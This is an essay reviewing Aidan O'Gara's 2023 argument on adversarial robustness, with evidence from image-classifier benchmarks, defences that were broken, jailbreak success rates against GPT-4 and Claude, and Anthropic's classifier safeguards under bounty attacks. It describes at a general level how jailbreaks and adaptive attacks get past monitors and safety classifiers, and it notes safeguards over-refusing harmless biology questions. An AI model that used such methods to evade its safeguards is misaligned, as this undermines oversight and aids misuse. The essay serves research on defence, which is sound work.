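# Aidan O'Gara's "Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse" (2023): the argument and the evidence

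## What the post argued in December 2023

On 11 December 2023, Aidan O'Gara published *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. He argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might be able to help people cause catastrophes within a few years, and that nobody knew how to make them refuse reliably. Researchers had made slow progress over a decade on the same weakness in other kinds of model, so he had little hope of a quick fix and wanted more people working on one. *Aidan O'Gara*, a later biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes him as a doctoral candidate in engineering science at Oxford and lists earlier research at the Center for AI Safety, Epoch and GovAI.

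### Adversarial examples, robustness and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or written to make a model err. The research nonprofit FAR.AI notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that written words can fool CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. For example, such a model may report a piano when shown a teapot labelled "piano". Most research has looked at subtler tampering, in which the attacker changes pixel colours too slightly for a person to notice. Similarly, a spam filter that stops "free money" may let the same message through if the sender replaces a letter with a digit.

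Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of it. A classifier that gets one photograph in a hundred wrong does well on random photographs, but an attacker will look for the ones it gets wrong and send only those.

Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about who is attacking, what they can see and what they can change. A defence that works against someone typing into a chat window may fail against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can slightly alter each pixel of an image.

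The usual attack on language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. O'Gara noted that the crudest jailbreaks, which asked for forbidden material as part of a film script, had mostly stopped working by the end of 2023, but stronger attacks still worked. He pointed readers to a public game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a secret protected by increasingly complex monitoring systems. Players do win, though it takes some effort.

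### The four steps

O'Gara begins by naming cyberattacks, mass manipulation and weapons of mass destruction as plausible routes from AI misuse to catastrophe, and finds biological terrorism the most convincing. In a class that Kevin Esvelt taught at MIT, undergraduates used a jailbreak to get past the refusals of several chatbots, and within an hour they had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. O'Gara also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told Congress in 2023 that models might fill in the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years. O'Gara conceded that the models of the day lacked key information, and that it was unclear whether they were more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. This part of his argument therefore depends on how he expected capabilities to develop. He offers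 much less support for the threats from cyberattacks and propaganda, and a commenter beneath the post doubted both, arguing that defenders can use AI to fix the security holes that attackers use it to find, and that people can ignore a persuader from whom they expect nothing good.

His next claim, that current models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, had the most direct support because other researchers had just tested it. In two sets of experiments from 2023, attacks drew harmful behaviour from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in more than 40% of attempts. The companies had blocked the specific prompts that researchers published, but the same method could produce an almost unlimited number of new ones. Models that accept images looked even easier to attack, because an attacker can make tiny changes to an image but can change text only in whole chunks. This evidence covered only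 one year's models and could soon be out of date.

The post therefore spends most of its length on the third claim, that the problem will not be easy to solve. The longest record comes from image classifiers. The best of them still got about three in ten images wrong on a standard test under a limited attack, and researchers had broken most of the published defences. O'Gara also cites programs that play the board game Go, and a text classifier that still failed badly even though the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained it specifically for reliability.

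The Go result is the most surprising of these. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but FAR.AI reports that its researchers trained an opponent that won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Training the opponent took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go program's whole purpose is to resist an opponent, and FAR.AI chose KataGo because the researchers expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

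O'Gara extends the worry to monitors, which are separate models or processes that inspect inputs or outputs for signs of misuse. A monitor is usually a model too, so an attacker can try to fool both it and the system it guards. One filter from 2023 had stopped a well-known attack on language models, but its designers had not tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

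O'Gara argues by induction. Models of very different kinds, built for different jobs, all turned out to be easy to fool and hard to fix, so he expects the same of language models. The strength of this argument depends on whether language models differ from the others in some way that helps the defender, and he gives reasons to think they might.

O'Gara's last claim is that progress is possible. Some of his reasons rest on existing results. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs built to make it fail, had improved robustness. So had certified methods, which guarantee a minimum level of performance against an attacker who can change the input only by a limited amount. His other reasons are conjecture, and he presents them that way. Text comes in discrete units, which may leave an attacker less room than pixels do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch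 for suspicious activity, block users and adapt to new attacks, options that research with narrow threat models had ignored. Better tests would also help distinguish defences that work from those that have not been tested against a strong attacker.

He adds that a defence that stops only some attackers is still worth having. Most people cannot invent a new attack, and many could do no more than write a prompt by hand. This is sensible, but it somewhat weakens his second claim, because the people who beat GPT-4's refusals in those experiments were specialists. The claim still has some force, because copying a specialist's jailbreak may take no skill.

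### People as the adversary

Writers on AI safety had already valued robustness for a different reason. Many plans for building safe AI use one model to train or check another. For example, developers commonly train a language model against a second model that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. If the second model overrates some bad answers, training will push the first towards them. Nine months before O'Gara's post, FAR.AI reviewed the main proposals of this kind and rated the danger high for several of them, including scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. In these cases the attacker is an AI system or just the training process.

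O'Gara worries that a determined person could trick a chatbot with good aims into helping with a weapon. By contrast, FAR.AI remarked in passing that an AI system with good aims "would not necessarily pose a danger" even if outsiders could exploit it.

The two pieces also favor different research directions. FAR.AI considered robustness a crowded field with modest results. It subjectively estimated a 20 percent chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI arrives and a 35 percent chance that it is never solved, and it preferred to look for safety methods that still work when some of their parts are exploitable. O'Gara drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same record because most researchers in the field had worked on image classifiers, and language models had received far less attention.

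O'Gara's case depends on two assumptions. The first is that closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, are more dangerous than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Otherwise a malicious user would retrain an open model to stop refusing instead of jailbreaking a closed one. The second is that malicious users can query the closed models, which would not be true if developers kept their strongest systems secret. O'Gara thought both assumptions would probably hold "over the next few years".

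O'Gara presented robustness as one of several measures against misuse. He wanted developers to routinely remove hazardous information from training data, and researchers to work on "unlearning", which tries to delete such knowledge from a model that has already learned it. He favoured legal liability for the companies, which he thought seemed unconcerned that people could make their models misbehave. He also supported work on biosecurity and cybersecurity that would make society less vulnerable whatever the models do.

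O'Gara wanted researchers and AI companies to put more effort into robustness, donors to give it more money, and the field to recognise it as a topic in technical AI safety. He made clear how much work he had in mind only in the comments, after Ryan Greenblatt argued that a provider could contain misuse with models no more robust than those of 2023. O'Gara answered that robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10 percent of the research that safety-focused researchers were then producing. He expected the field to grow to something like 10,000 people later in the decade, and feared that the few topics it concentrated on could not absorb them all. This is a modest conclusion for a post about catastrophe, and a critic cannot refute it just by naming a better use of one researcher's time.

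### Biological misuse since 2023

Amodei told Congress that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, "incompletely and unreliably". He said that extrapolating two to three years ahead, a period that ended in 2026, suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of those steps if nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since published its own assessment in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains it as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make one. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.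 Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, because the model still failed in ways that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company released the model with expanded biological safeguards.

Anthropic's finding on CB-2, the higher threshold, is less secure than its finding on CB-1. Earlier in 2026, in its card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, the company called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. It had already rewritten the threshold by then, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier model's card. The old wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists, which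 is strictly harder. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Mythos 5.1 pointed out that the company's assessment depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. These objections don't affect the finding on CB-1, which is the one relevant to Amodei's forecast.

A laboratory trial seems to point the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to carry out tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to pick.

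Four people in the first group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the second (6.6 percent). The models had no safety classifiers running, so classifiers cannot explain the result. Participants often could not get accurate answers for the DNA design task, where the models produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

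The more detailed results suggest that the models may have helped somewhat. People with access to them did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3), a difference just short of statistical significance. They also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked at higher rates than people without access. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Its failure to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none, though it does count against a very large one.

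The trial and the system card are compatible, partly because they concern different models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also measured how much hands-on work untrained people managed in eight weeks, while Anthropic was judging what its model could contribute. A model can provide most of the knowledge a novice needs, and the novice may still fail to complete the work. Anthropic made its judgment in order to decide which safeguards to apply, and a company in that position has reason to assume the worse case when the evidence is unclear.

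Amodei was therefore roughly right about the direction and the date, according to the company he runs. The strong form of his forecast describes a model supplying all the missing steps to someone who lacked them, and neither document shows that. The first step of O'Gara's argument requires only that the help is real and growing, and that a provider would be reckless to offer it to everyone.

The misuse that Anthropic has reported so far involves people with more training than the novices in the trial. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which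 quotes The New York Times, scientists had used Claude for similar work in several cases, and Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Perfect robustness would not have settled that question, because asking for help with a grant application does not require a jailbreak.

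## Evidence from image classifiers: benchmark scores and broken defences

Researchers have attacked and defended image classifiers, O'Gara's main example, more than any other kind of model. Scores on the standard test rose quickly until 2020 and slowly after that. Many published defences failed as soon as somebody attacked them competently.

### The standard test

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs that each belong to one of ten classes, such as cats or trucks, and a classifier has to name the class. The test set has 10,000 images. In the usual robustness test, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent of the range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255.

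*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores all defences in the same way. Its measure, robust accuracy, is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Calculating this exactly is intractable even for very simple networks, so the leaderboard estimates it with AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs. They run one after another, each on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. Three use full knowledge of the classifier's parameters, and the fourth uses only its outputs. The score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find a harmful change that all four missed.

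A classifier without a defence has no robustness on this test. RobustBench lists an ordinary one that classifies 94.78 percent of images correctly when they are unaltered and 0.0 percent under attack.

### Adversarial training

The leading entries all rely on adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective in a form equivalent to this:

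$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The attacker changes the image by $\delta$, and the condition under "max" limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255. The classifier $f$ has parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is large when $f$ gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst case over images, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average small.

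The inner maximum is too hard to solve exactly, so developers approximate it. They start from a small random change, calculate which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss, take a small step that way, and trim anything that goes over the limit. Leading methods take ten such steps for every training image, so each round of training needs about nine times as much computation as usual. If the approximation is weak, the model trains only against weak attacks and will not resist strong ones.

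### The record since 2018

The table shows the main steps in the record on RobustBench. AutoAttack dates from 2020, so the scores for older models are retrospective.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with a multi-step attack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | An objective that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
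| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network, with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | A redesigned network and 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and better-chosen model sizes | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by 5 over the next three years. It has risen by 2.6 since then, and the newest entry dates from 2024.

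O'Gara's figure of three failures in every ten images was accurate in December 2023, when the top score was 71.07 percent, a failure rate of 28.9 percent. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2024, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used as a test question for language models, shows the same top score. However, the top model also misclassified 6.7 percent of unaltered images, so the attack accounted for about 22 of the 29 percentage points. The current record holder fails on 26.3 percent of attacked images.

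MeanSparse is an extra operation that developers can add to a classifier after training. The 2024 record holder scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack with it, but a stronger attack adapted to the operation lowered this to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original model's score. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08 to 68.94 percent. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with a hundred classes, RobustBench records a fall from 44.78 to 42.25 percent. In all three cases the apparent improvement disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust model because it ranks models by AutoAttack score alone.

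### How high the score could go

Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of those images by using seven different generators. In total they measured 233 combinations of model and dataset, and fitted formulas to the results. With synthetic images of perfect quality, their main formula becomes

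$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. With poorer images, $E$ is higher and a larger dataset helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to beat the previous best score by about one point, with the same amount of computation and a model less than a third of the size. With more computation, they reached 73.71 percent. Earlier progress had been slow partly because record holders used computation inefficiently, on models that were too large for the amount of data.

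The longer forecast is much less encouraging. They predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record model took a little over 10^21. The forecast extends a fitted curve across nearly nine powers of ten, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even a very large error would not change the conclusion that present methods cannot reach human performance through scale alone.

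Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the curve should level off below 100 percent. They showed three members of the research team and GPT-4 the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. The people were 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified all the other test images correctly, they would have averaged 90.46 percent over the whole test, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31 percent.

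The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly matched its label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the attack had made the picture look like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it.

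This makes 100 percent the wrong target. Researchers chose the 8/255 limit on the assumption that no permitted change would alter what an image shows, and for some images that assumption is false. A classifier that gives such an image its old label is marked correct even though the label no longer fits. The size of the problem is uncertain. The invalid images make up 7 percent of the test set, and the average human error was nearly 10 percent, but only three people took part, and they knew what the study was for. The attacked images were also specific to one classifier, and an attack on a different one would produce different images.

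The record is 26 points below a perfect score and 17 points below the human estimate, so the lower target explains only part of the shortfall. Removing the invalid images leaves almost the same gap, with the model at 79.49 percent and the estimate for people at 96.46 percent. A ceiling near 90 percent doesn't fully explain the slowdown either. Researchers closed nearly half of the remaining distance to that ceiling between 2018 and 2020, but only about a third in the next four years.

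### The cost in ordinary accuracy

O'Gara mentioned an apparent trade-off between robustness and standard performance. Papers on robustness usually report the clean accuracy of their own model but not that of an undefended one, so Bunzel set out to provide this comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard.

The 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 test average 87.49 percent accuracy on unaltered images, 12 points below the best undefended classifier's 99.50 percent. That comparison exaggerates how much accuracy the defences lose, since the best undefended classifiers also use better designs. Comparing each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design gives an average gap of 7.6 points, which still means the defended models make more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary photographs. In many cases Bunzel could find no published score for the exact design and had to use a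 similar one, but the average gap for exact matches alone is nearly the same, at 7.9 points.

The gap is larger on harder tests. On CIFAR-100 it is 17.5 points compared with similar designs, or 14 compared with exact matches. On ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs, it is 8.5 points, even though the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much.

The best models lose less accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 average 93.65 percent. Although the trade-off is real at any given time, the record holders in the table have improved in both clean and robust accuracy since 2018, and more training data seems to help with both. A company that used such a model today would still lose several percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs in return for protection against an attack that might never come.

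### Difficulty or fading interest

For the period before 2024, the difficulty of the problem is a better explanation for the two years without a new record than a lack of effort. Researchers were publishing thousands of papers on the subject, and the leading groups were adding tens and then hundreds of millions of synthetic images to gain a few points.

The lack of new record scores since 2024 is weaker evidence, because researchers still use the benchmark but often to study something other than the highest possible score. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), from November, is about making adversarial training more stable and less compute-intensive. It reports 50.45 percent under AutoAttack for a small network, which is 23 points below the record but good for a fast method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*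 (2026) also tests its additions on fairly small networks with long-established designs.

An AI company could have spent far more on CIFAR-10 than anybody has, and presumably saw no reason to. At the chip speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume, a single chip could train their record model in a month or two. By their rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took tens of times as much computation. If the test still mattered to well-funded groups, the score might be a few points higher today, but it probably wouldn't be close to the ceiling, because the fitted curves flatten well before that.

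### Defences that failed

The record scores come from defences that survived testing, but most defences did not. Four published defences at the bottom of the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2 percent, and two of those appeared at major conferences.

Carlini has probably broken more defences than anybody else. In 2017 he and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all ten. A year later, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on a flaw called obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

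Obfuscated gradients are easy to mistake for robustness. Most attack programs calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, then use the result to alter the image and cause an error. A defence can make this calculation useless, for instance by making the network's output jump around erratically. The program then fails to find an image that fools the classifier, although plenty of such images still exist and an attack that works around the defence will find them.

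By 2020 most researchers knew about this problem, and nearly all papers proposing a new defence tested it with an adaptive attack. The share had been close to zero in 2017 and about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this had solved the problem. The researchers chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for every one they chose. All thirteen did substantially worse than originally claimed, and most gave no real protection. One was a detector meant to flag altered images, and the new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent without the detector flagging anything. The researchers sent their results to all thirteen teams, and the twelve that replied confirmed them.

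Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences without new techniques, using simpler attacks that worked better than those in the original evaluations. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had combined so many goals in one attack that it achieved none of them.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gave three reasons why reviewers kept accepting such papers, and did not accuse anybody of bad faith. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people without a security background. Each major conference was receiving fifty to a hundred new defences and had too few expert reviewers, so some bad ones got through by luck. Someone who has spent six months building a defence also has no incentive to break it, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

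Standard tests have helped, within limits. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, notes that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than fifty defended models, all but one scored lower, often by over 10 points. RobustBench also excludes three kinds of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without making a classifier more robust, such as those that add randomness. But Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they could break completely by hand. They concluded that no automatic test can replace an attack designed for the specific defence, and the MeanSparse scores four years later support this conclusion.

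*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack changes images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is true of an attacker who runs AutoAttack unmodified, but AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten ten detectors with attacks designed to evade them.

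O'Gara attributes to Carlini an estimate that 90 percent of published defences are roughly useless. Carlini's own published remarks are less exact. He wrote in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019) that several hundred papers had proposed defences and that most of these were "quickly broken". In *yet another broken defense*, he wrote that he had personally broken over thirty published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. Together, the three studies above found serious faults in 30 of the 32 defences they examined. This is consistent with the 90 percent figure, but the 32 were not a random sample of the literature.

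Adversarial training is the main exception. Croce and colleagues point out that two early versions, in the first two rows of the table, have withstood many thorough evaluations. The protection is real but partial. Most other new ideas failed, and adversarial training itself improved slowly and with considerable trade-offs.

Carlini's 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, was gloomier. He showed them a defence from that year's leading computer security conference. The classifier got 92 percent of clean images right, and the paper's own attack raised its accuracy to 100 percent on a sample. Carlini changed one character in the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent. He then showed that the trend in 2020 had suggested the best defences would reach about 90 percent robust accuracy by 2024, but their scores had plateaued despite more than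 nine thousand papers in ten years.

The record has risen nearly eight points since late 2020, so "plateau" is slightly too strong, but he was right that progress had slowed. He also suggested that researchers may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model. The provider of a closed model does not give attackers that access, so these scores may understate the robustness that provider could achieve.

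He said text might be easier to defend than images. But while he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

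## Evidence from attacks on language models, 2023 to 2026

When O'Gara wrote, researchers had been attacking chatbots seriously for about a year, and he took his main figures from two studies. Zou and colleagues got harmful responses from GPT-4 in 46.9 percent of attempts and from Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, in 2.1 percent. Shah and colleagues got them from GPT-4 in 42.5 percent and from Claude 2 in 61.0 percent.

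The attack success rates in the two studies are nearly the same for GPT-4 but differ by a factor of 29 for Claude 2. An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. Zou and colleagues developed their prompts on open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones. These prompts transferred well to GPT-4 but poorly to Claude 2. Shah and colleagues used a different method that required only sending text and reading the replies, and Claude 2 had little protection against it. The two teams also made different requests and judged the answers differently.

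A low score against one attack is weak evidence about the next. The first study alone would have suggested that Claude 2 was about twenty times safer than GPT-4. Many of the image defences likewise resisted one attack and failed against another. Refusal training did work when people simply asked. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers in only 0.23 percent of Shah's tests.

### Redwood's injury classifier

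Redwood Research had a much narrower goal, which was to build a system that continued stories without ever describing an injury, as far as its researchers could tell. They used adversarial training to build a classifier that would catch descriptions of injury. In their view, success would have been the first demonstration that a deep learning system could avoid a hard-to-define disaster with extremely high reliability.

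The team fell well short of its goal. The classifier still missed injuries in randomly sampled text, and adversarial training had not reduced that failure rate. After the team published its results, someone using its rewriting tools took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned the passage a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury.

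The researchers did not take this as proof that the goal was impossible, because poor choices in their training process could explain the result. The result still counts against the expectation that robustness is easy to achieve in text. Almost any reader can recognise an exploding eye as an injury, but recognising some kinds of dangerous chemistry takes an expert.

### Whether the image record carries over to text

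O'Gara thought language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, because text is discrete and a provider can watch for attacks and adapt. In 2024, a researcher who had written about robustness and AI risk for some years commented on LessWrong that the problem now looked "much more tractable" for language models, though progress on images remained extremely slow.

Javier Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argued in a 2025 position paper that the move to language models had made the problem of adversarial robustness harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the usual tests on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, there is a fixed limit on how much the attacker may change a picture, and every picture has one correct label. But a jailbreak can be any text, and somebody has to decide whether the model's answer gave real help with something dangerous.

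Carlini's view that text may be easier to defend but harder to test is compatible with both positions. If he is right, a good score could result from a strong defence or a weak test, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The most useful evidence since 2023 therefore comes from tests that record how hard skilled people tried to break the defence and what resources they used.

### Classifier safeguards

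The main new defence since O'Gara's post is the classifier safeguard, a monitor that checks what the user sends and what the model writes, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. In chemistry, for example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model generates examples of both kinds. The developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the result.

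One classifier checks the user's message. A second scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop the answer partway through. It learns to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the full answer will be harmful.

Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a novice building a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell when an answer was wrong. Stopping universal jailbreaks is easier than meeting Redwood's target, because a classifier that misses one dangerous answer in ten would fail Redwood's test but may still make the model useless for a long project.

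The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to meet that standard only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

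The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Anthropic reported that one of those later versions raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing. That version blocked over 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but it was not the version tested in the 3,000 hours of human attacks.

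A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that people had found ways past the original design. They compared it with two replacements, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column shows the compute each design uses relative to the original, which is set at 1.

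| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 1 |
| One classifier that sees both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1.5 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | about 0.3 |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the original design were universal jailbreaks, which got the model to answer all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers found two vulnerabilities in the second row, compared with about four expected at the original design's rate, but the counts are so small that this difference could easily be luck. Across the second and third rows they found seven, compared with about fifteen expected at that rate, which is harder to attribute to chance.

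Anthropic's final version gets cheaper still by reusing numbers that the main model has already computed. As the model processes token $t$, it produces a long list of internal values, $\psi_t$. A linear probe turns them into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offset learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no extra computing. It screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system cuts computing by a factor of more than 40, but that is relative to the computationally intensive design in the second row. Relative to the original design, the factor is about 27.

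The final version flags 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. In more than 1,700 hours, no attacker got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This result is impressive but warrants some caution. According to a footnote, attackers in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak at that level of detail for the design in the third row, but experts outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

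An average over all traffic also hides differences between users. A safeguard that most customers never notice can be a serious nuisance to a biologist. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to biology questions written by specialists. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless questions in October and 57 percent in early November. Some of those refusals may come from the model's own training instead of a classifier.

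Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had evaded the original classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore get worse advice, and a novice would struggle to notice. Cunningham and colleagues cautioned, however, that the gap between the two scores suggests someone could find an attack that lowers performance less.

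### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with companies to attack their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. They also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier system by finding and applying a publicly known attack. Getting such answers from the later system took over 7 hours and required a new attack.

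This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems, and AISI found much less improvement elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He also acknowledged that expert time is a rough measure. Anyone who copies a finished jailbreak can avoid the hours of work it took to develop.

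In data from a public contest, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This gave little support to some researchers' expectation that more capable models would resist attack simply because they would understand what was going on. Davies attributed the large gains to companies that had invested in classifiers and additional training. This helps O'Gara's case, since it implies that better models will not automatically be more robust. Davies also said that the field was "a long way from cracking it" and that attackers had improved whenever defenders did.

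### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

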